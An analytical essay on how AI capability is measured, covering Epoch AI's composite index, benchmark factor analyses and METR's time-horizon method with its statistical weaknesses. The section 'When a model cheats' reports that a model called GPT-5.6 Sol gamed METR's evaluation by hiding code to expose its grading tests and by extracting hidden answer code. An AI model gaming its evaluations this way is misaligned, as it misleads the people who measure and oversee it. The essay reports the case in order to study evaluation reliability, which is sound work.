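Two composite indices can disagree about which model leads. In July 2026, Opus 5 was one point ahead of Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index, but on the ECI it scored 159 to Fable 5's 161. Such small gaps can easily depend on which tests each index includes.

### Is there one general ability to measure?

A single capability score makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and they do. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank models identically. Correlations were nearly as high between benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding (0.68), as between those in the same category (0.79).

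Other researchers have used factor analysis to estimate how much of the variation in benchmark scores a single factor could explain. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation for 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that one factor explained 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. Earlier results supported a single factor less clearly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews an analysis in which the average correlation was 0.56 and the results suggested separate but correlated factors for comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. It also reviews work by Ilić and Gignac, who found an average correlation of 0.73 and named the common factor "Artificial General Ability".

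The share of variation that one factor explains depends heavily on the tests. If five exams all reward knowledge and reasoning, one factor will explain most of the variation in results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* draws this lesson from its finding that many popular benchmarks measure much the same thing. The share was lower in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, where Greg Burnham analysed a more varied set of benchmarks that included computer use and vision. He used principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted sums of benchmark scores that capture the most variation. The first component had positive weights on the main benchmarks and captured about half of the variation.

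The second component was much smaller and only borderline significant. It gave positive weights to benchmarks of office work and computer use, and negative weights to vision and very hard mathematics. Burnham first interpreted it as skill at these practical tasks combined with weakness at vision and perhaps mathematics, but a colleague identified the pattern as Claude. Burnham named it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's, and GPT-5 scored lowest.

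Ho and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the errors of their one-number formula. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted at fixing software bugs. Claude models generally did worse than predicted at working out where a photograph was taken, while Google's Gemini models did better. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well at mathematics as one would expect from a model with a general score of 160.

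Burnham describes two worlds that could produce a dominant first component. In the "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it makes them better at everything. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve them all at once. For example, if coding and legal reasoning were unrelated but every laboratory worked on both each year, newer models would be better at both, and the two scores would correlate strongly.

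Release dates account for some of the agreement between benchmarks. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark. But *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* removed the linear trend over time from its data, and the correlations between all eight of its benchmarks remained positive. This is decent evidence that release dates aren't the whole explanation. It doesn't rule out the contingent world, because among models released in the same month, those from the richest laboratories may be better at everything because their developers spent more on everything.

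After removing the general factor, the same paper found two clusters of benchmarks, one covering harder mathematics and graduate-level science and the other covering school arithmetic and short programming tasks. The remaining scores in one cluster were negatively correlated with those in the other, with correlations as low as −0.80. Some of this is an artefact, because subtracting a common factor from a handful of scores forces some of the remainders to be negatively correlated. With so few models and benchmarks, the clusters are suggestive at most.

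Burnham takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models didn't become exceptional at mathematics as a by-product. He sees stronger evidence in how much developers spend on specialised training data, which they would need less if skills transferred freely. A better test would be whether general capability still predicted scores on an unusual benchmark that no developer had prepared for. But outsiders don't know what models were trained on, so they can't be sure which benchmarks are unusual. Both worlds produce much the same ECI scores, but only the deep world gives a reason to be confident that a high score extends to tasks that nobody has tested or trained for.

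### People don't fit on the same line

The one-number formula has a much bigger problem when people take the tests. Expected scores always rise with C, so the formula predicts that a person with a higher C than a model will do better on every benchmark. Most people get nearly perfect scores on ARC-AGI's visual puzzles but score close to chance on GPQA, a graduate-level science exam. Many models show the opposite pattern. No value of C can put the same person above a model on the puzzles and below it on the exam.

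In August 2026, researchers extended the index to handle this. They added nine human tiers as test-takers, from an average person to committees of experts. The version with a single ability score could include these tiers only after the researchers dropped eight benchmarks that people find easy. They then scored every test-taker on four abilities and let each benchmark weight them differently. If a person scores 3 for puzzles and −1 for science, and a model scores 1 and 4, the person can now rank higher on a puzzle benchmark while the model ranks higher on a science one. The four-ability version was much better than the single scale at predicting scores the researchers had left out.

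They named the four axes after the benchmarks that define them:

| Axis | Where the best models stood against people |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles) | Probably above the average person, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every human tier |
| Agentic capabilities (long tasks) | About level with a skilled generalist |
| Legacy question-answering (older tests) | Below people, but nobody had run the main tests on current models |

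The second row mostly reflects how much models can recall across a whole field, not whether they can do scientific research. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the exam, the best model scored 95%, experts scored 81%, and the skilled generalist scored 22%, slightly worse than guessing.

The four axes are much less firmly established than the need for more than one. Only 6% of the possible results existed, and without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the software settled on different sets of axes. To get a stable answer, the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that each new release in a family of models probably improves on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs put the human tiers far lower on the agentic axis than the other six did, and fit the scores equally well. In those four runs, the best models were close to passing every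 human tier at long tasks. There are only a handful of human measurements on that axis, so there isn't yet enough data to tell which answer is right.

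## What do METR's time horizons measure, and where does the measure run out?

METR bases its scale on human performance, so it doesn't have to place people on a scale made for machines. It times human experts on a set of tasks, gives a model the same tasks, and estimates how long a task must take the experts for the model to have a 50% chance of completing it. That length is the model's 50% time horizon. Hours of skilled human work are easier to picture than 150 points on Epoch AI's index.

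### From success rates to hours

The tasks take people from a second to more than 20 hours. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can mark them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people METR pays to attempt the tasks are professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions as the models and work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person finishes in an hour and another in four, METR records two hours. If nobody tried or finished the task, a researcher estimates its length.

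Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve, the same S-shape that Epoch AI uses:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length and h is the model's 50% horizon. The slope, β, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Unlike Epoch AI, METR bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes humans, and estimates only h and β for each model.

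Suppose an invented model gets these results:

| Time a person needs | Success rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 91% | 10 to 1 |
| 20 minutes | 75% | 3 to 1 |
| 3 hours | 25% | 1 to 3 |
| 10 hours | 9% | 1 to 10 |

In every row, the odds equal 60 minutes divided by the task's length, so the curve fits when h is 60 minutes and β is 1. The odds are even at 60 minutes, so the 50% horizon is one hour. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, which the curve reaches at 15 minutes. Real results never fit a curve this exactly, so METR chooses the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. It also gives each task less weight if it belongs to a large family of similar tasks.

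The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If β were 0.5 instead of 1, the invented model's 80% horizon would be a sixteenth of its 50% horizon, or less than four minutes. Real models can have gaps nearly as wide. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports horizons for that model of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar, since unreliability is the main problem with these systems. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks, and that a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so METR expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. That is a reasonable guess, but Marcus is right that nobody has the data to confirm it.

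### What a two-hour horizon doesn't mean

METR originally gave GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. This refers to how long tasks take people, not how long GPT-5 can run unattended. When AI agents succeed at a task, they typically finish it several times faster than a person would.

GPT-5's chance of success on a two-hour task was often far from 50%. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knows which of these groups their task belongs to could therefore predict the outcome much better than they could from the horizon alone.

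METR doesn't count many short tasks as one long task. It would treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. A long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

METR compares models with capable newcomers to a project, such as freelancers or new employees. Someone who already knows the project would often be much quicker, so METR warns that its times probably overstate how long an expert needs on the job. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do what an experienced employee does in a day.

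The measure also doesn't cover all kinds of work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin cites differences between test tasks and real ones, which METR itself had listed. The test tasks involve no other agents, rarely require careful use of a limited resource, and rarely penalize mistakes. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. METR largely accepts the premises and says that an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could automate all jobs. But Witkin's conclusion seems too strong, because a model that can't debug a program under these easy conditions is unlikely to do it under harder ones.

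### Three figures for GPT-5

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which METR first published in March 2025, evaluated 12 leading models released from 2019 to 2025. From earlier to later models, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew about 3.3 times each year.

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because the instructions were confusing or a model could cheat. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but people had completed timed attempts at only five of them, and researchers had estimated how long the other 26 would take.

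The new suite made recent progress look faster. Among models released since 2024, the doubling time fell from 109 days to 89, which raises the implied yearly growth in time horizons from tenfold to seventeenfold. For models since 2023, it fell from 165 days to 131. Measured from 2019, it stayed at about 196 days, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models.

On the new suite, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 57% and 35%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, although the models hadn't changed. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models make the trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks had a slightly different mix of difficulty. It also re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, so the two trends don't cover exactly the same models.

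METR then corrected its estimates on 3 March 2026. Its software had penalized steep curves, which made every fitted curve slightly too shallow and inflated the 50% horizons of strong models. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The estimate for GPT-5 started at 2 hours 17 minutes, rose to 3 hours 34 minutes on the new suite, and was about three hours by April.

### What happens near the longest tasks

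*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces METR's time horizon estimates from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to four minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein, a METR researcher, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

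The interval is so wide because locating the curve requires failures as well as successes. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, and few come close. Suppose a model succeeds at 70% of eight-hour tasks and nobody has tested it on anything longer. Its 50% horizon would be about 19 hours if the slope β were 1, and about 33 hours if β were 0.6. Results on the longest tasks can't show which slope is right, so results on much shorter tasks determine the estimate.

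In a March 2026 study of the method's assumptions, Alexander Barry of METR showed that a model's 50% horizon can fall when its results improve. Opus 4.6 had failed a few tasks that take people less than 15 minutes. When Barry changed all of those failures to successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. The 80% horizon rose, as it should with better results, nearly doubling to over two hours.

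Barry also tried other curves. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The version that best predicted results on held-out task families used one slope for every model and estimated a horizon of a little over eight hours for Opus 4.6. METR's usual curve therefore isn't clearly the best choice, though the alternative estimates mostly fell within METR's published intervals.

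Barry considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. About 15% of the suite is public. Leaving those tasks out changed most models' 50% horizons by 5% to 10%, but it cut Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one that Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and Barry found no sign of memorised answers. So a legitimate improvement on a few similar tasks was enough to add almost five hours to the model's horizon.

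Shashwat Goel's *How to game the METR plot* had warned about this sort of problem in the original suite. Only 14 of the suite's tasks fell between one and four hours, the range that mattered most for the leading models of 2025. A developer that concentrated on the same kinds of task could raise its model's horizon without intending to game anything. METR has since added long tasks, which helped for a while. The upper end of Opus 4.5's interval dropped from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate.

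By May 2026 the models had caught up with the task suite again. METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five tasks in the suite were that long. The forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that Mythos had broken the graph. Marcus replied that this was true only at a 50% success rate, and that plenty of room remained at higher rates. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives Mythos an 80% horizon of four hours, well inside the suite's range. That figure is probably better for comparing the strongest models, although it also depends heavily on the fitted curve.

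### Is the exponential trend built into the method?

Goel's second objection is that METR's method produces the exponential trend almost automatically. If a suite has tasks lasting 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours, and each new model can handle one more task than the last, the horizon doubles with each model. A steady gain in the number of tasks solved therefore becomes exponential growth in hours, which looks like a straight line on METR's logarithmic axis. Goel also notes that METR tends to add models it expects to advance the frontier, and that developers are trying to improve at these kinds of task.

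The objection explains part of the line's shape but not its pace, because the formula doesn't determine how many months pass before a model solves the next task. If models had stopped improving for a year, the line would have gone flat, and if they had improved twice as fast, it would have become steeper. METR also compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic trends in its 2025 data, and the exponential fitted much better than the other two. That result shows progress was fairly steady on this scale, but it doesn't show whether equal distances on the scale represent equal improvements.

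METR assumes that multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor always makes it harder for a model by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI models, Fithian (2026) let the data determine the relationship instead and found that difficulty hardly changes between about 2 and 30 minutes. METR's assumption works fairly well outside that range. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

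Much of the increase from GPT-4's time horizon of four minutes to o1's 40 minutes fell within that easy range. The later increase, from 40 minutes to several hours, probably required a larger improvement than the same proportional increase had earlier.

### How good are the human times?

People vary widely in how long they take to do the same task. Barry estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. A task listed at 16 hours could easily be a four-hour task. The longest listed times are especially suspect, because the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated.

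Barry tried to correct for this by adding more noise to the task lengths, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The correction lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. The method is rough, and Barry couldn't rule out a reduction of zero or of 60%.

Another problem with the timings has the opposite effect, making models' horizons too short. METR averages only the successful attempts. If one person finishes a task in three hours and two others give up after six, METR records the task as three hours long, which is surely too short for a typical expert. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%. Witkin's complaint that METR relies on a small and unrepresentative group of people is also relevant. Most of them went to universities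 ranked in the world's top 100, and a slower group would have produced longer times and therefore longer horizons.

The growth rate is much less sensitive to these errors. If every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles and the doubling time stays the same. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but none of the variations it tested changed the doubling time by as much as 10%.

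One possible exception is that METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people. The recorded lengths of those tasks would then be too short, and the true growth rate would be higher than published. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this. The reanalysis also kept the same tasks. When METR changed its tasks in January, the doubling time since 2024 fell by nearly a fifth, so the trend, though robust to timing errors, is less robust to a change of tasks.

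### Other tasks give other horizons

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied time horizons to benchmarks from several fields, in response to the complaint that METR measures only software. Models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more in science questions, mathematics contests and programming, and these were doubling every two to six months. On tasks that require a model to see and operate a computer screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at similar rates. The horizon for self-driving grew more slowly, doubling about 0.6 times a year. None of the fields showed growth clearly slower than exponential, though the study covered mostly fields that already had benchmarks.

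Even within programming, both the length of the horizons and their doubling time depend on the task suite. METR's announcement of the original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, reported a doubling time of under three months on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. That estimate used people's guesses about how long the repairs would take rather than timed attempts. In early 2026, estimates based on WeirdML's unusual machine-learning tasks gave a doubling time of about five months and horizons almost four times as long as METR's.

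METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so no single number describes how long a task AI can do. A horizon of "twelve hours" means twelve hours of the sort of work in METR's suite. Forecasts that extend the trend to the automation of AI research have the same limit.

### When a model cheats

When METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated at a higher rate than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same basic agent software. Longer tasks alone wouldn't fix this problem. In one case Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade its work. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

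METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The usual rule probably understates what Sol could do, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting the cheating attempts as successes credits Sol with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the resulting interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR declined to endorse any of the three, so it had to rely on other trackers instead of the time horizon. It judged from Sol's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model wasn't far ahead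 of its rivals.

### What METR has published since

Even before Sol, METR's main page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a horizon. METR explained there that it has limited capacity and publishes an estimate only when it can stand behind it. As of 6 October 2026, the last update logged on the page was still the one from 8 May that added Mythos, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

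Others have estimated time horizons beyond METR's range by converting scores from other indices. Naam describes a rule of thumb that about five points on Epoch AI's index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Benjamin Todd used Anthropic's internal version of that index to estimate that the strongest available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. The rule comes from models that METR's suite could still measure, and the suite contains no tasks that long, so the estimate assumes that the relationship holds beyond the range where anyone has tested it.

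METR has also tried a measure with no maximum score, so it can't saturate the way a pass-or-fail test does. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes this "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which an AI agent and a human expert would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent achieves more for the money. METR tested the measure in July 2026 on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. The six AI models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300, and the best of them, Opus 4.8, achieved a gain of about 1.5%. The contest is only one project, however, and METR considers the human cost very uncertain.

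METR overhauled its time-horizon chart in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports evaluations of public models on work relevant to AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays coverage by MIT Technology Review, says the update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

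Models did worse on tasks that required judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks like these test abilities that the original suite left out, but they lack its main convenience, automatic scoring.

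## How can the same progress look like a straight line or an explosion?

METR's time horizons have grown exponentially for years, while Epoch AI's index has climbed in nearly straight lines. The charts cover mostly the same models, yet METR's suggests that progress is about to explode and Epoch's suggests steady improvement. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that the two charts show essentially the same progress on different vertical axes, and that neither axis measures capability itself.

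### Six points for every doubling

A model's raw score on METR's suite is the share of tasks it completes. When Lewis plotted raw scores against release dates, the exponential curve disappeared and the chart looked much like METR's logarithmic chart. Each gain of about six percentage points corresponded to a doubling of the 50% horizon.

The table applies that rule to five invented models, starting from a score of 50% and a horizon of one hour. Its last column uses Epoch AI's observation that, when the index launched, five points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's horizon.

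| Raw score | 50% horizon | Hours gained | log₂ of the horizon in hours | Index points above the first model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 hour | | 0 | 0 |
| 56% | 2 hours | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 62% | 4 hours | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| 68% | 8 hours | 4 | 3 | 15 |
| 74% | 16 hours | 8 | 4 | 20 |

If the models came out six months apart, the scores, the logarithms and the index points would each plot as a straight line, while the horizons would curve sharply upwards.

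The six points come from the range of task lengths that METR (2026) describes. The shortest length, one second, has to double about 17 times to reach the suite's upper limit of 30 hours, so if task lengths were spread evenly across those doublings, each would contain about 6% of the tasks. In METR's formula, a model's chance of success depends on the difference between the logarithm of its horizon and the logarithm of the task's length. Doubling the horizon therefore shifts the whole success curve by one doubling of task length, so the model can be expected to complete about another 6% of the tasks. The real spread is slightly uneven, and the rule breaks down near the longest tasks because the suite has none beyond them.

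Goel made a similar point with hypothetical tasks, and Lewis's plot shows that the point roughly holds for METR's actual results. The choice between a straight line and an explosion therefore has to be based on something other than the models' performance.

### Which scale has equal steps?

Saying that progress has sped up means comparing the sizes of gains, which requires an interval scale. Lewis argues that a test score can provide one only through two links, the first from the score to the trait the test measures and the second from that trait to what people care about.

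A score that is only loosely linked to an ability can still rank people by it. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but that doesn't mean they are 50% better. The size of the gap is meaningful only if the link from the score to what it measures, and the link from that to the ability, are both almost as reliable as physical laws. Sprinting comes close, because someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional. A stopwatch measures a footballer's speed just as well, and faster players tend to be better, but running 10% faster doesn't make someone a 10% better footballer.

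As an AI system's success rate rises, most of its value can come either late or early. An autopilot that makes the right decision 99% of the time may be as useless as one that manages 90%, so nearly all the value comes from the last fraction of a percentage point. By contrast, a system that produces a scientific breakthrough on 1% of its attempts might already transform the world, and raising its success rate to 2% would matter less than getting it to 1%.

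Epoch AI's index has this problem too, because its assumed S-shaped curve determines how large a gain in capability each gain in score represents. Lewis concedes that replacing the curve with another reasonable one would hardly change the overall trend. Even a model's rank on the index correlates at about 0.97 with its score.

He is more worried by the assumption that every benchmark follows the same shape of curve, only shifted or stretched. Suppose models are improving more slowly each year, but each new benchmark covers a narrower band of difficulty than the last. Scores on the new benchmarks would still shoot up. Epoch AI's method can detect the narrowing and correct for it, but only by assuming that chess puzzles, science exams and coding tasks all follow curves of the same shape. Without that assumption, the data can be used to rank the models but not to measure how far apart they are.

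A stricter index could include only benchmarks with equal discrimination. One extra unit of ability would then multiply a model's odds of a right answer by the same amount on every question, so the steps would be equal. But they would measure only the ability to answer benchmark questions, and the link between that ability and general capability would be as uncertain as before.

Time horizons have a different weakness, which comes from people rather than machines. Lewis suggests that the time a person needs grows exponentially with the gap between a task's difficulty and the person's ability:

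time ≈ 10^(difficulty − ability)

An adult can recall an answer from the multiplication table far faster than a child who hasn't learned it can work it out. The same adult might need weeks with textbooks to answer a question a doctoral student in mathematics could answer in an afternoon. These times differ by orders of magnitude, but few people would say the three people's abilities differ that much. Psychologists have found a similar pattern in response times, and METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than its hired testers at tasks taken from maintaining METR's code. If Lewis is right, models that improve at a steady rate will have exponentially growing horizons because of how human working time varies with ability.

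This makes the logarithm of the horizon a plausible scale for capability, but it doesn't prove that equal steps on the scale are equal gains in capability. "Difficulty" and "ability" in the formula are estimates that depend on a model's assumptions. Fithian's finding that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI also suggests that the steps are uneven. The argument therefore gives a good reason to distrust the explosion, but a weaker reason to trust the straight line.

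### One upgrade larger than all earlier progress

Lewis tests the literal reading of time horizons, in which each extra minute represents the same amount of capability, on two successive models. The 50% horizon was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. On this reading, the upgrade added 426 minutes, which is more than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would likewise be about 30 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Ho and colleagues, using their own scale, described the later step as possibly twice as large.

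The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, and Lewis admits that the comparison may be unfair. On the 80% horizon, the upgrade added only about 40% as much as all earlier progress. But better measurement wouldn't remove the problem, because anything that doubles every six months gains as much in the latest six months as in its entire earlier history.

Assuming that METR's figures are too high by some constant factor doesn't change this implication either. If horizons in real jobs were a tenth as long, the two models would have horizons of 29 and 72 minutes, and the upgrade would still add more time than all earlier progress combined. People who accept the usual caveats about METR's tasks often make this kind of adjustment, keeping the exponential curve and moving it down.

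Someone could accept the conclusion and blame our intuitions. Human senses work roughly this way, since each equal step in perceived loudness requires multiplying the physical intensity. Lewis replies that the same would then have to apply to people. A child who grows up to earn a doctorate in mathematics would have become many thousands of times better at mathematics, and an AI could be a hundred times better than the average expert and still far from the best human work.

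I think the comparison rules out treating hours as units of intelligence, but not as units of work. One upgrade could add more hours to the longest job a machine can usually finish than all previous upgrades combined.

### The case for hours and the case for points

Lewis acknowledges that hours are a reasonable unit of productivity, since employers pay for labour by the hour. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* argues that task length relates directly to real-world outcomes, which gives meaning to a model's absolute performance as well as its rank. A manager would learn very little from a score of 74% on an unfamiliar benchmark, but could at least recognise "a day of programming work" as an amount.

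The close fit between models' success and the logarithm of human time was also an empirical finding. METR's researchers measured the times separately, and the models could have failed at short and long tasks equally often. Something like this happened on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs. A job's price should be a decent proxy for an engineer's hours, but Thomas Kwa, writing for METR (2026), reports that it didn't predict whether models would succeed, and doesn't know why.

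But a model with twice the horizon doesn't necessarily save twice the labour. Kwa says that if a better model needs human help half as often, its remaining failures will probably be more complicated, so each one will take longer to fix. He trusts the long-run growth rate of horizons on software and research tasks much more than any single model's figure.

Epoch AI defends its scale as linear. It says that a rise from 100 to 110 should, in theory, be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, though other things people care about, including time horizons, need not rise in proportion. This claim is modest but needs testing. Lewis notes that people can often rank the differences between things as well as the things themselves. For example, most would agree that the United States and North Korea differ more in how democratic they are than Iceland and the United States do. Researchers could similarly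 ask experienced users to compare pairs of upgrades without seeing the scores, then check whether their rankings match the index.

A reader who replied to *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* thought the puzzle was smaller than it looked, because steady gains on an index like Epoch AI's and exponential gains in horizons are the same progress in different units. Lewis makes largely the same point. This explains how to convert one chart into the other, but not which chart's equal distances represent equal gains in capability.

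Even on a logarithmic axis, the curve's future shape is uncertain. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* found that four shapes of growth fitted METR's data equally well. With a straight line on that axis, horizons would pass 125 years of work between mid-2031 and late 2033, while with a line that curved upwards they would do so between mid-2028 and early 2032. Kwa sees a good argument that horizons must eventually outpace any exponential, since an AGI could presumably handle tasks of any length and would therefore have an infinite horizon. In that case the chart would shoot up as AGI approached, even if the underlying improvement were steady.

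Measuring temperature once posed a similar problem. Early thermometers disagreed about the size of a degree because mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently. Scientists gradually resolved this by improving their instruments and their theory of heat together. Lewis thinks AI measurement might follow the same path, but with a harder start. The thermometers differed only slightly and shared fixed points such as freezing and boiling, while measures of AI have completely different shapes and few fixed points in common.

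### One falling error rate, three trends

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows how a single cause can produce both a straight line and an explosion. In its simple model, a task consists of independent steps, and one mistake ruins it. If the chance of a mistake at each step is ε, a task of n steps succeeds with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. The horizon, meaning the longest task with an even chance of success, is therefore about 0.69/ε steps, so halving the error rate doubles it.

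| Error rate per step | Success on a 20-step task | "Nines" of reliability per step | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 44% | 1.4 | 17 |
| 2% | 67% | 1.7 | 34 |
| 1% | 82% | 2.0 | 69 |
| 0.5% | 90% | 2.3 | 138 |

The third column counts factors of ten in the error rate, so 99% reliability is two nines and 99.9% is three. From one row to the next, the gains on the 20-step task shrink, the number of nines grows by a constant amount, and the number of steps doubles. Real tasks are more forgiving because agents can notice and repair their mistakes, but the example shows that the same improvement can look like a slowdown, a straight line or an explosion.

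The choice of measure affects whether a developer with less money can catch up with the leader. Fogelson and colleagues compare a leading developer, whose spending on computing power grows exponentially, with one on a fixed budget that benefits only from better hardware and algorithms. On any measure with a maximum, such as success on a fixed task, the fixed-budget developer eventually catches up. On a measure without a maximum, the gap lasts forever unless the measure grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power. Time horizons grow much faster than that, and so does Epoch AI's index, which rises roughly with the logarithm of computing power.

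An engineer who checks an agent's work every few hours might therefore eventually find cheap models good enough, while one who wants to delegate the longest possible project will keep paying for the best. Similarly, export controls on chips would only delay a rival on the first kind of task, but could hold it back indefinitely on the second. These results hold in the long run, and even on the first kind of task, the gap between weaker and stronger models can widen for years before it closes.

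### Win rates

Games offer a scale with a real unit. In the Bradley-Terry model, each player has a strength, and a player with twice an opponent's strength wins two games out of three. Doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of beating any opponent, and a player with zero strength always loses. Chess's Elo rating is the logarithm of this strength, with 400 points for every factor of ten. A program that gains 400 points every few years improves in a straight line on the Elo scale while its Bradley-Terry strength grows exponentially.

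The unit is the odds of winning, which is what a chess player wants to know, but it works less well for anything that isn't a contest. Lewis imagines that Alice is 10% more productive than Bob. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will almost always hire Alice, while one who notices only differences of 50% will choose almost at random. Alice's rating in the contest for jobs therefore depends on how small a difference the employer can detect, even though her work is the same in both cases.

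Treating a benchmark as a contest between the model and its questions doesn't solve this. On the maths test, the pupil with 6 out of 10 has odds of 3 to 2 of answering a question correctly, and the pupil with 4 has odds of 2 to 3, so by this measure the first is 2.25 times as strong. Dividing their marks gives 1.5, and neither figure is a believable ratio of mathematical ability.

### Prediction loss

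Developers also track loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Loss is measured in units of information and falls smoothly as computing power increases, which makes it one of the most regular measurements in AI. Fogelson and colleagues cite one standard estimate that halving the removable part of the loss takes about 90 times as much computing power.

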